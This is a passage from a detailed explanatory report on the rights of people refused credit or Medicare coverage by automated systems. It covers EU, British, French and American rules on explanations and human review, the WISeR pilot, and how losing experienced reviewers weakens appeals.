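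The test depends on how lenders use the score in practice, which an applicant can't see. In the SCHUFA case the test was easily met because the German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. In other cases, someone would have to compare scores with outcomes over many applications to learn whether the lender refuses 98 or only 60 of every hundred people with a low score. The Court of Justice set no threshold, and a lender without analysts may not know how often it refuses people with low scores.

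### What counts as an adequate explanation

SCHUFA left open how much the agency must disclose. The answer came in a dispute over a phone contract worth ten euros a month. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer, known in the proceedings as CK, obtained a ruling that the agency must explain the logic of the assessment. The agency supplied nothing more, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the agency had already done enough. The enforcement dispute then reached the Court of Justice of the EU (2025).

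In February 2025 the Court took a position much closer to Selbst and Powles than to their opponents. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data to reach its result. The Court tied this to Article 22, since a person who doesn't understand a decision can hardly contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the rule, as the academic blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025) explains. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses that Huang and Grote describe.

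An agency needs a record of each decision to explain what it "actually applied", because the model may have changed since. It also needs someone who understands the model well enough to pick out the few details that make the explanation intelligible. An agency that has kept the software but lost its analysts can still send the formula or a list of every step, but the Court ruled out both as explanations.

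Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law said that the right of access generally did not exist where an answer would endanger a business secret, a provision that datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, quotes in full. The Court rejected any such blanket exemption. A company that thinks part of the explanation is secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right of access and decides what the person may see. This is much better for the applicant than Loomis's position in Wisconsin, where the formula stayed secret from the judge as well. But the official who receives the model may understand it no better than the applicant does, and Alshehri found such expertise scarce in British review bodies. The process is also slow. The case concerned a phone contract, and the Vienna court had sent its questions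 in 2022.

### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission's version would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. It would also let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

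Under the present wording, an applicant can argue that a lender with underwriters on staff has no need to refuse her by software alone. That argument is weaker if the lender has dismissed its underwriters. The Commission's second change would remove the argument altogether.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have changed position on amending Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text because it appeared to drop the changes to the article. The changes later returned in a milder form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, keeps both the right in Article 22 and the right to contest, but its recitals would still confirm that an organisation may automate a decision that a person could have made.

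The omnibus could also affect access to evidence. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse Article 15 requests from people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A person who requests her file to challenge a loan decision might be refused on that ground. The May draft sets a narrower test, which requires the organisation to show that the person had an abusive intention, but its recitals give a request meant to harm a judicial procedure as one example. An applicant's lawyer would need to know how courts will distinguish such a request from one made to prepare a case.

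None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A month later, Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, still described the Commission as working through its changes. As of December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 therefore remain as legislators wrote them in 2016, read in light of the two judgments. Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22 for most data through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but organisations must still inform people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result.

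### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision is strongest when software decides alone, so a lender can avoid it if an employee takes a real part in each refusal. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers that case. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, so it is mainly useful for decisions in which an employee took part.

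Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, decide eligibility for essential public benefits, or price life and health insurance, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Someone whose bank freezes her account because a program flags possible fraud therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

It is hard to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date. Days before that, a separate and faster part of the omnibus package became law, and the National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

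A lender could answer that the rule classifying credit scoring as high-risk is in Section 1, and that until this rule applies there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The applicant could point out that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the list already exists. The wording seems to favor her, but she would have to win this argument before she could dispute the loan decision itself.

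The postponement hurts a loan applicant even if she wins the right to an explanation. It delays the duty of the company that sells a system to supply instructions that let the buyer interpret its output. It also delays the buyer's duties to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and to tell people that it is using such a system on them. Until December 2027, a lender may owe an applicant an explanation that its supplier has no duty to help it write, and the applicant may not know she can ask for one.

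### American adverse-action notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say that the applicant didn't score highly enough. These rules apply whether or not an employee took part in the decision, so applicants avoid the European dispute over whether a decision was "solely" automated.

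Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons based on factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal one. It need not list many, since more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. Lenders can choose among methods for picking the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants.

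The choice can change the answer. Suppose a lender requires 190 points and Dana scores 150.

| Factor | Dana | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Time at address | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Income | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 190 | 215 |

By the first method, Dana's biggest shortfall is 25 points, for time at address. By the second, it is 35 points, for her repayment record. With three factors, a lender would probably mention both. In a model with fifty, the top factor by one method may not be among the top four by the other, and the lender complies either way. The averages come from a particular group of past applicants and go out of date if nobody recalculates them.

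The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice. If a lender refuses credit even partly because of a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors that lowered it. It must tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her file and that she can dispute what is in it. It must also state that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it, which is roughly what SCHUFA unsuccessfully argued in court.

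This second notice is more useful to Ana than "serious delinquency on credit file", because it names the bureau whose file lists the other woman's card. It can still be sent after staff cuts, since the bureau's name and the 60 days are the same in every letter. It does not guarantee that the bureau will correct the entry. Neither statute requires a bank to give reasons when it closes an account based on its own fraud model, without a bureau's report.

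The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that the rule has no exception for models too complicated to summarise. A lender that can't give specific and accurate reasons for a model's decisions may not use the model, and not understanding its own methods is no defence. Lenders often use a second program to estimate which factors mattered to the model, but under the circular they must be able to check that those estimates are accurate. In 2023 the Bureau added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on its sample form if the real reason is something else. For example, a borrower refused because of where she shops must be told more than "purchasing history".

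Circulars don't bind lenders the way a regulation does, and since the withdrawals of 2025 lenders have had to look to Regulation B itself. The regulation still requires them to give specific, principal reasons, and nothing in it excuses a lender whose model is hard to understand. Applicants have mainly lost a regulator that was pressing lenders to meet this duty.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by regulating high-risk systems from 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that had already singled out the Colorado law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement.

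The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, so a decision is still covered if an employee signs off on it at the end. In Skadden's summary, an adverse outcome is one that materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them a materially worse price. Including price helps borrowers, because a lender could offer Ana the loan at a punishing rate instead of refusing it. Lenders and insurers get some special treatment, though, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

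The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a suit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* reports that the state's attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules clarifying the disclosures. In December 2026, Coloradans therefore have neither the old right nor the new one.

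From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations let a person ask a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, including lending, to explain the technology's logic and how the business used the result. The business does not have to disclose trade secrets. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The underlying statute also exempts data that financial institutions handle under federal privacy law and data in credit reports, so the right will do little for most people whose lender turns them down.

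### A bought model that nobody can explain

A lender buys a scoring model from a software company and later doesn't replace its two analysts when they leave. The lender refuses Tomasz credit because the model puts his risk of default at 0.13, above the limit of 0.10. His notice gives the reason as "short time at current telephone number". This is accurate, because he has had his number for five months, and his estimated risk would have been 0.08 if he had had it for two years. When Tomasz asks why his telephone number matters, nobody at the lender knows, and the software company replies that the factor is predictive.

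It may well be. Perhaps people in debt change their phone numbers to escape collectors, in which case Tomasz could offer his clean repayment record. Perhaps identity thieves apply with new numbers, and he could bring his passport. Or perhaps the factor mostly picks out recent immigrants, and he could have a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination by national origin. He can't tell which to argue, and neither can the person who reads his complaint.

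In the United States the lender has almost certainly met its legal duty. The commentary on Regulation B states that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The Bureau doesn't accept ignorance as a defence, but that doesn't help Tomasz, because its position was aimed at lenders that can't say which factors mattered, and this one can. Regulation B requires more only if the model scores an applicant's age. To use a bought model that does so, a lender has to validate it against its own borrowers' records, and the analysts who would do that have left.

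European law is less clear. In the lender's favour, the "procedure and principles actually applied" describe what the model did, and the Court accepted that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. A program can write such a statement, for example "With the same number for two years, you would have been approved." Against the lender, the Court required an explanation so that people could contest the decision, and this statement tells Tomasz which fact counted against him without giving him anything to dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to some of the evidence that would justify a reversal. Tomasz can certainly check the figure of five months, but it is correct.

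A court would probably accept the letter and then ask what the lender did when Tomasz objected. That is a problem for the lender, because Tomasz has a right to contest the decision and the lender has no one who can discuss it with him. Buying the model doesn't shift the duty, as long as the lender runs the software itself. If the seller calculates each score on its own computers and the lender draws strongly on it, SCHUFA suggests that the seller owes Tomasz an explanation too, and the seller may still employ someone who understands the model.

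French public bodies face a stricter rule. Under a 2016 law, a citizen who asks about an algorithmic decision can get the data used, their source, the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied in her case. The law also covers decisions to which software merely contributed. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may let an algorithm decide alone only if it has enough command of the system to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in her case. An agency in the lender's position would have to put a person back into the process or stop using the system. The rule doesn't apply to private lenders, but it is the only one of these that makes losing the experts a legal problem in itself.

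The American answer also depends on the reason code being accurate, and someone has to keep it accurate. Suppose the supplier of telephone data starts recording the date of a customer's latest contract instead of the date she got her number. Anyone who renews a contract then appears to have a new number. The lender's notices still give the reason as "short time at current telephone number", which is now false for thousands of people and breaches Regulation B. An analyst might have noticed that refusals jumped in the month of the change. Without one, the lender will probably first learn of the error from applicants who have had the same number for ten years, and its staff will have to decide whether to believe them.

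## The legal right to a human reviewer

If a lender operating in the EU uses software alone to refuse a loan, Article 22(3) of the GDPR obliges it to provide a human reviewer when the applicant asks for one, hear the applicant's side and let them contest the decision. But the article sets no qualifications for the reviewer, so on its wording alone, the lender could assign a newly hired clerk.

### What makes a review meaningful

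The EU's national data protection authorities addressed this gap in joint guidelines, revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds. The authorities apply much the same standard to an employee who takes part before the decision. If she routinely passes on the computer's result without any real influence on it, they still treat the decision as solely automated. The guidelines don't bind courts, but lawyers treat them as the starting point.

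Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a longer list in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making. It adds more in *Human review*, a page mainly for the technical and compliance staff who check AI systems. These two texts and the EU's AI Act together contain five tests of whether a review is meaningful.

| Test | EU guidelines on Article 22 | ICO | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
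|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Capability to change the decision | Training to understand the system's outputs, limits and risks | Necessary competence and training |
| Information | All relevant data, and what the person adds | The same, including the original facts | Output that the overseer can interpret |
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Discretion to alter the decision | Power to disregard or reverse the output |
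| Independence | No requirement | Independent reviewers who can influence senior managers | No requirement |
| Time | No requirement | A manageable caseload | "Necessary support" |

Ana's appeals officer would pass the test of authority, since he could have approved her loan. He had the bureau's file but not her address history, and he didn't know why an address would matter. Nobody can tell from his reply how long he spent on her appeal.

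Under Article 22(3), the reviewer comes from the organisation that made the decision, which limits how independent the reviewer can be. In practice, independence means that the reviewer didn't make the original decision and won't suffer for disagreeing with it. Someone who wants more independence than that needs external review.

Courts have begun to consider whether human reviewers are competent. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had made those decisions. The court thought the employees' role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, so it treated the decisions as solely automated.

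By this reasoning, an organisation that cuts staff can bring its decisions under Article 22. Suppose each of a lender's underwriters considers 20 applications a day and sometimes overrules the software. Article 22 doesn't cover those decisions, because a competent person takes part in them. If the lender then dismisses the underwriters and has a clerk sign 300 refusals a day, the clerk has about a minute and a half for each. The refusals are now solely automated, even though the software is the same, so the lender owes a human review to applicants who ask, but it no longer employs the underwriters who could have done the reviews.

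### The British rules

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. All the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.
- Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
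- Article 22C sets out the safeguards. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

A British lender can therefore use software to refuse Tomasz without showing that automation was necessary, and his main protection is the safeguards in Article 22C. An insurer that uses health records takes a greater legal risk when it cuts staff. If its remaining employees no longer understand the cases they sign, its decisions count as solely automated decisions on sensitive data, which Article 22B forbids unless an exception applies.

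The ICO distinguishes human involvement from human review, which it calls human intervention, so an organisation can't count one as the other. A manager who samples refusals each month doesn't provide human intervention, because the applicants didn't ask for the check.

The ICO expects a suitably qualified reviewer to have all the data the system used, consider any new evidence, and keep a record of the review. The organisation has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It should also monitor the results, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. Rare reversals could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers can't tell when it is wrong. To find out which, organisations could use what the ICO calls mystery shopping, planting misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

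The ICO tells organisations that they must understand the rules or factors behind their automated decisions well enough to explain them, and should be able to verify the results. This would help Tomasz directly, because "the factor is predictive" doesn't meet that standard. But the ICO wrote this in guidance that was still a draft when last updated in March 2026, and a court could decide that Article 22C requires less.

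### The AI Act and its overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design each system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 14, they should also stay aware of automation bias.

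Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It comes closer to a staffing rule than any other European provision on this subject. A bank that left one junior employee to oversee a system that scores every applicant would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

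Neither article helps Tomasz in December 2026, because the omnibus postponed both to December 2027. Even after that date, they won't give him a reviewer. An overseer may never open his file and has no duty to reopen a decision because he objects. He would still rely on Article 22(3) of the GDPR for human review and on Article 86 of the AI Act for an explanation.

If an employee takes a real part in refusing someone's application, Article 22(3) doesn't apply, so the applicant could get an explanation but have no right under either law to have the decision reviewed. The drafters may have assumed that a competent person had already considered the case properly, which is reasonable only while the organisation employs such people.

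### France's rule on appeals

Where a national law authorises automated decisions, as it often does for public agencies, Article 22(3) doesn't apply and that law must supply the safeguards. France's safeguards are unusually specific. Article 47 of its data protection statute lets an agency decide individual cases by algorithm alone, but a decision is void if it doesn't state that an algorithm produced it. The agency can't use sensitive data in these decisions, and it can't decide an administrative appeal against them by algorithm alone.

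The Constitutional Council relied on the safeguards when it upheld these rules in June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC. It inferred from them that an agency may not let an algorithm decide alone if the agency can't disclose how it works without breaching a legally protected secret. It also inferred that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A model that keeps retraining itself on new cases therefore can't decide alone if nobody at the agency checks the new version.

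The statute also imposes a duty to master the algorithm, including changes to it. An agency may understand its program on the day it goes live, but if it then loses the two people who follow the updates, it may be breaking the law a year later even if it has taken no further action.

These rules remain in force, but an agency could comply with them in form only. The ban on automated appeals covers decisions made *solely* by algorithm, and the statute doesn't say what the official who decides an appeal has to know. If he reruns the program and signs the result, a claimant would have to persuade a court that he contributed nothing. The statute expressly makes a decision void when the notice is missing, but not when the agency has lost mastery of the program, so a court would have to decide what follows from that loss. The question would most likely arise when someone asks for the detailed explanation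 she is entitled to and the agency can't produce it.

### A duty without a number

None of these laws sets how many reviewers an organisation must employ. The AI Act makes one small exception for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not limit how many matches those two people may handle in a day.

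The law understandably sets no minimum number of reviewers, because a lender with a hundred refusals a year needs a different team from one with a million. But the only limit that is easy to check is the one-month deadline. Suppose a British lender gets 250 requests for review a month and a careful review takes 40 minutes, for a total of 167 hours of work. If the lender keeps one reviewer with 130 working hours a month, she completes 195 reviews and the backlog grows by 55 a month. During the fourth month, new requests start to take longer than a month, which puts the lender in breach.

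The lender can meet the deadline by cutting each review to 31 minutes, or to 16 with a half-time reviewer. Its records would then show every request answered on time, and only someone who read the files could see that the reviews had got worse. A deadline without a quality standard pushes a short-staffed organisation to confirm automated decisions quickly.

A lender must still provide the review even if it has no one competent to do it. Breaches of people's rights under the GDPR can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the person affected can claim compensation for the harm. An authority can also order the organisation to stop the processing, in which case a lender would have to stop automatic refusals until it had hired a reviewer. The GDPR doesn't make the refusal itself void, however, so Tomasz could win his complaint about the missing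 reviewer and still not have a loan.

An authority will act only if it knows about an inadequate review, but an applicant can't tell from a signed reply whether the reviewer understood the model. The Amsterdam court learned about Uber's employees because drivers sued and Uber had to answer.

### Medicare's promise of a clinician

The United States has no general right to a human reviewer, but some programs promise one. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, promised one in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031.

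The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Either way, one of six technology companies, each assigned to one state, does the review and may use AI. If the company won't approve an advance request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

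The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a human to review every refusal. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* specifies that an "appropriately licensed" clinician or clinical reviewer must confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. In *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, the chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told Bloomberg Government that his company's computers can approve a request but never refuse one, and that they pass the rest to a physician or nurse.

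This design is sensible because a patient loses nothing when software approves too readily. But the clinician's check comes before the refusal, when nobody has objected yet, so in the ICO's terms it is human involvement. The resubmission corresponds to human review, and the same company handles it.

#### What CMS found in the first three months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records about the pilot. The records released on 27 October include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson (2026) reports their contents in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

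| Contractor | What CMS wrote | The contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days against a limit of three | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters on advance requests to doctors or patients | Blamed a compressed start; said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review |
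| Virtix Health, Washington | Doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension | None in the release |

If, as Zyter says, clinicians reviewed the Arizona requests on time, then CMS's safeguard worked but made no difference to the patients, because nobody told them or their doctors the result. A denial letter that gives no reason does similar harm. A doctor can resubmit as often as she likes, but she can't send the missing scan until she knows which criterion the request failed.

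Hanson cautions that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care, but other evidence shows delays. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. EFF found one request in the records that had gone unanswered for 83 days. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). CMS can discipline a late contractor, but the patient still has to wait for a decision.

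About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every advance request until the software was ready. That protects patients but gives up the savings. Some Ohio doctors still complained in March of waiting weeks for an answer, so the approvals evidently didn't reach everyone.

#### How the clinicians fare on the five tests

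In *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS asks that reviewers have clinical expertise relevant to the service as well as a licence. This standard of competence is better defined than any in the GDPR, but it covers knowledge of medicine, not of the software. A clinician who knows a great deal about spines may still not know what errors the program tends to make.

Senators asked the GAO whether CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before launching it. The GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have, because the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies. The regional contractors that process Medicare's claims still issue the payments and denials, but they have to follow the WISeR company's decisions. The GAO noted the clinician requirement and said the effect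 on coverage decisions was unclear.

People involved in the pilot describe it differently. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health, in *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, that CMS employees make the final determinations, and Humata's chief executive suggested that CMS had authority over denials. The GAO relied on the published notice, which is stronger evidence than one unnamed engineer. The disagreement still matters, because a doctor contesting a decision needs to know who can change it.

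CMS sets a maximum time of 72 hours, but its published safeguards include no minimum. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. These figures don't prove the refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it already suspected of waste. Over about 60 working days, 20,000 refusals come to more than 330 a day. Reviewing them would take 14 full-time clinicians at 20 minutes each, or two at three minutes each. Either team would satisfy the rule that a clinician must review every refusal. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) records that EFF questioned in an October analysis whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. Answering that would require staffing figures or the reviewers' logs.

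Less is public about the information the clinicians get. They have the doctor's documents, but CMS and Humata both declined to tell Bloomberg Government how Humata's algorithm works. A clinician who sees only that the program could not approve the request has to start from the file, while one who also sees a draft reason for refusal may be tempted to adopt it.

#### Paying the reviewer for refusals

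The reviewers' independence is the weakest point. Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, whatever they decide, but a WISeR company earns money only from requests and claims that don't end in payment. CMS bases the fee for an advance request on the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality.

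CMS argues in its FAQ that the rest of the formula discourages wrong refusals. The company gets one payment per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and bears the cost of every resubmission. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions, pays inaccurate companies less and can remove them from the pilot. EFF found in the pilot's reporting guide that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

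Whether that is enough depends on how often doctors contest refusals. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. If it correctly refuses 1,000 requests, it earns $100,000. Suppose it also wrongly refuses 200 requests, and CMS cuts all its payments by 10% because of them. If doctors get 80 of the 200 reversed, 1,120 refusals stand at $90 each and the company earns $100,800, slightly more than before. If they get 100 reversed, it earns $99,000. The example leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk of removal, which would both strengthen CMS's argument. But it also assumes that the audits catch the errors, which favours CMS.

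A salaried clinician might not care about any of this, and nothing in the released letters shows that a company told its clinicians to refuse more. But the company decides how many clinicians to hire and how many cases to give each one with the formula in mind.

CMS's broader defence is that Medicare's coverage criteria haven't changed and that prior approval has worked before. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an evaluation of prior approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, which found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The evaluation is good evidence that advance review can be safe, but weaker evidence about WISeR, because the regional contractors ran the ambulance scheme and had no share in the savings.

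#### What a patient has to do to appeal

Medicare's ordinary appeals still apply, and a WISeR company has no say in them. But a patient can't appeal a refusal of advance approval. As DLA Piper (2026) explains, the doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, then perform the service and submit a claim. A patient who can't risk the bill goes without the injection and has no denied claim to appeal. His case then counts as money saved, and the company keeps its fee. The recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, by contrast, kept receiving their payments until the hearing.

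He can still resubmit, but that can be slow. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, mentions a Washington patient who needed more than two months to overturn a wrong denial.

In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, and a House committee's ban on its funding stalled. Congress could still stop the pilot in the next spending bill, since the stopgap law now funding the government expires on 11 December 2026.

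If Medicare's WISeR model continues, more patients will depend on the regional contractors, whose staff handle the first level of Medicare appeals. According to PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, the head of CMS wants to cut those contractors' budgets by 30% while having them do the same work.

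## What reviewers know and what is lost when they leave

Budget cuts at Medicare's contractors would not change a patient's right to appeal. The worry is that the right would be worth less. The reasoning behind that worry has four premises:

1. To correct a wrong decision, someone has to reconstruct it and recognise when a case is an exception.
2. Much of the knowledge this takes is in people's heads and not in documents.
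3. Staff cuts remove that knowledge faster than anyone writes it down.
4. Nothing the organisation has left does the job as well.

If all four premises are true, more wrong decisions will survive a challenge even though the law on appeals has not changed. There is a serious objection to each premise, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

### When a good record is enough

The objection to the first premise is that any careful person can find the mistake if the decision record is complete. This is true of many mistakes. If a clerk typed a monthly income of $2,400 as $24,000, a reviewer needs only to compare the record with the payslip, which a new employee could do as well as an experienced one.

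Ana's appeals officer needed a reason to doubt the default, and only the analyst would have had one. A complete record would not have helped him, because everything in it was consistent with the refusal.

How much a staff cut matters therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose 100 people challenge refusals that are all wrong. In 80 cases the mistake is visible in the record, and in 20 someone has to recognise an exception. An experienced reviewer corrects 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 86 in total. A newcomer with the same records also corrects 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second, or 74 in total. If the errors were split evenly between the two groups, the experienced reviewer would correct 80 and the newcomer 50. These figures are invented, but an organisation could estimate its own by noting how reviewers found the error in each past reversal. In lending,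 HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience and use without having put it into words. A researcher once asked a man who processed unemployment claims in California why he kept passing questions to senior colleagues. "I've only been here 17 years," he replied, adding that the people who really knew the system had been there for 25 or more. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues use this story in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) to show how long it can take to learn to judge these claims.

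*Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for software that helps colleagues share what they know, gives several reasons why employees write down so little of it. They don't know who would benefit, nobody prompts them, and they are too busy to explain. Some also hide what they know because they compete with their colleagues. An employee who expects layoffs has a motive to do the same.

Writing down everything reviewers know might not be enough to preserve it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work of people who run chemical plants and similar processes. She argued that an operator's knowledge of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". People taught it in a classroom without practice will not understand or remember much of it. Written procedures can't cover every possibility, so managers expect the operator to fill the gaps. She found it ironic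 to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

Defenders of automation reply that caseworkers were slow and inconsistent, and that some of what they "knew" was prejudice. There is good evidence for this. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy which applicants they favoured for jobs and loans. Both groups preferred applicants of their own nationality. Even the analyst's address check at Ana's lender may have delayed good applicants, though nobody counted how many.

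This objection is a good reason not to return to the old way of making first decisions. It is a weaker argument against keeping experienced people for appeals, which exist for cases where a consistent rule gives the wrong answer.

### Losing staff and hiring them back

Organisations have always lost knowledge, but slowly. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how engineers used to absorb some of a colleague's expertise while they reviewed code, mentored juniors and looked for faults together. When AI takes over that shared work, any knowledge that nobody recorded in a form AI can use is lost completely when an expert leaves, and "no amount of model improvement can recover the lost expertise". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that organisations which replace people with AI also lose the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures and to train successors.

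Neither paper measures how much a particular organisation lost, and both draw mainly on engineering. But the point about successors applies directly to appeals, because junior caseworkers learned the rules on the easy cases that software now decides.

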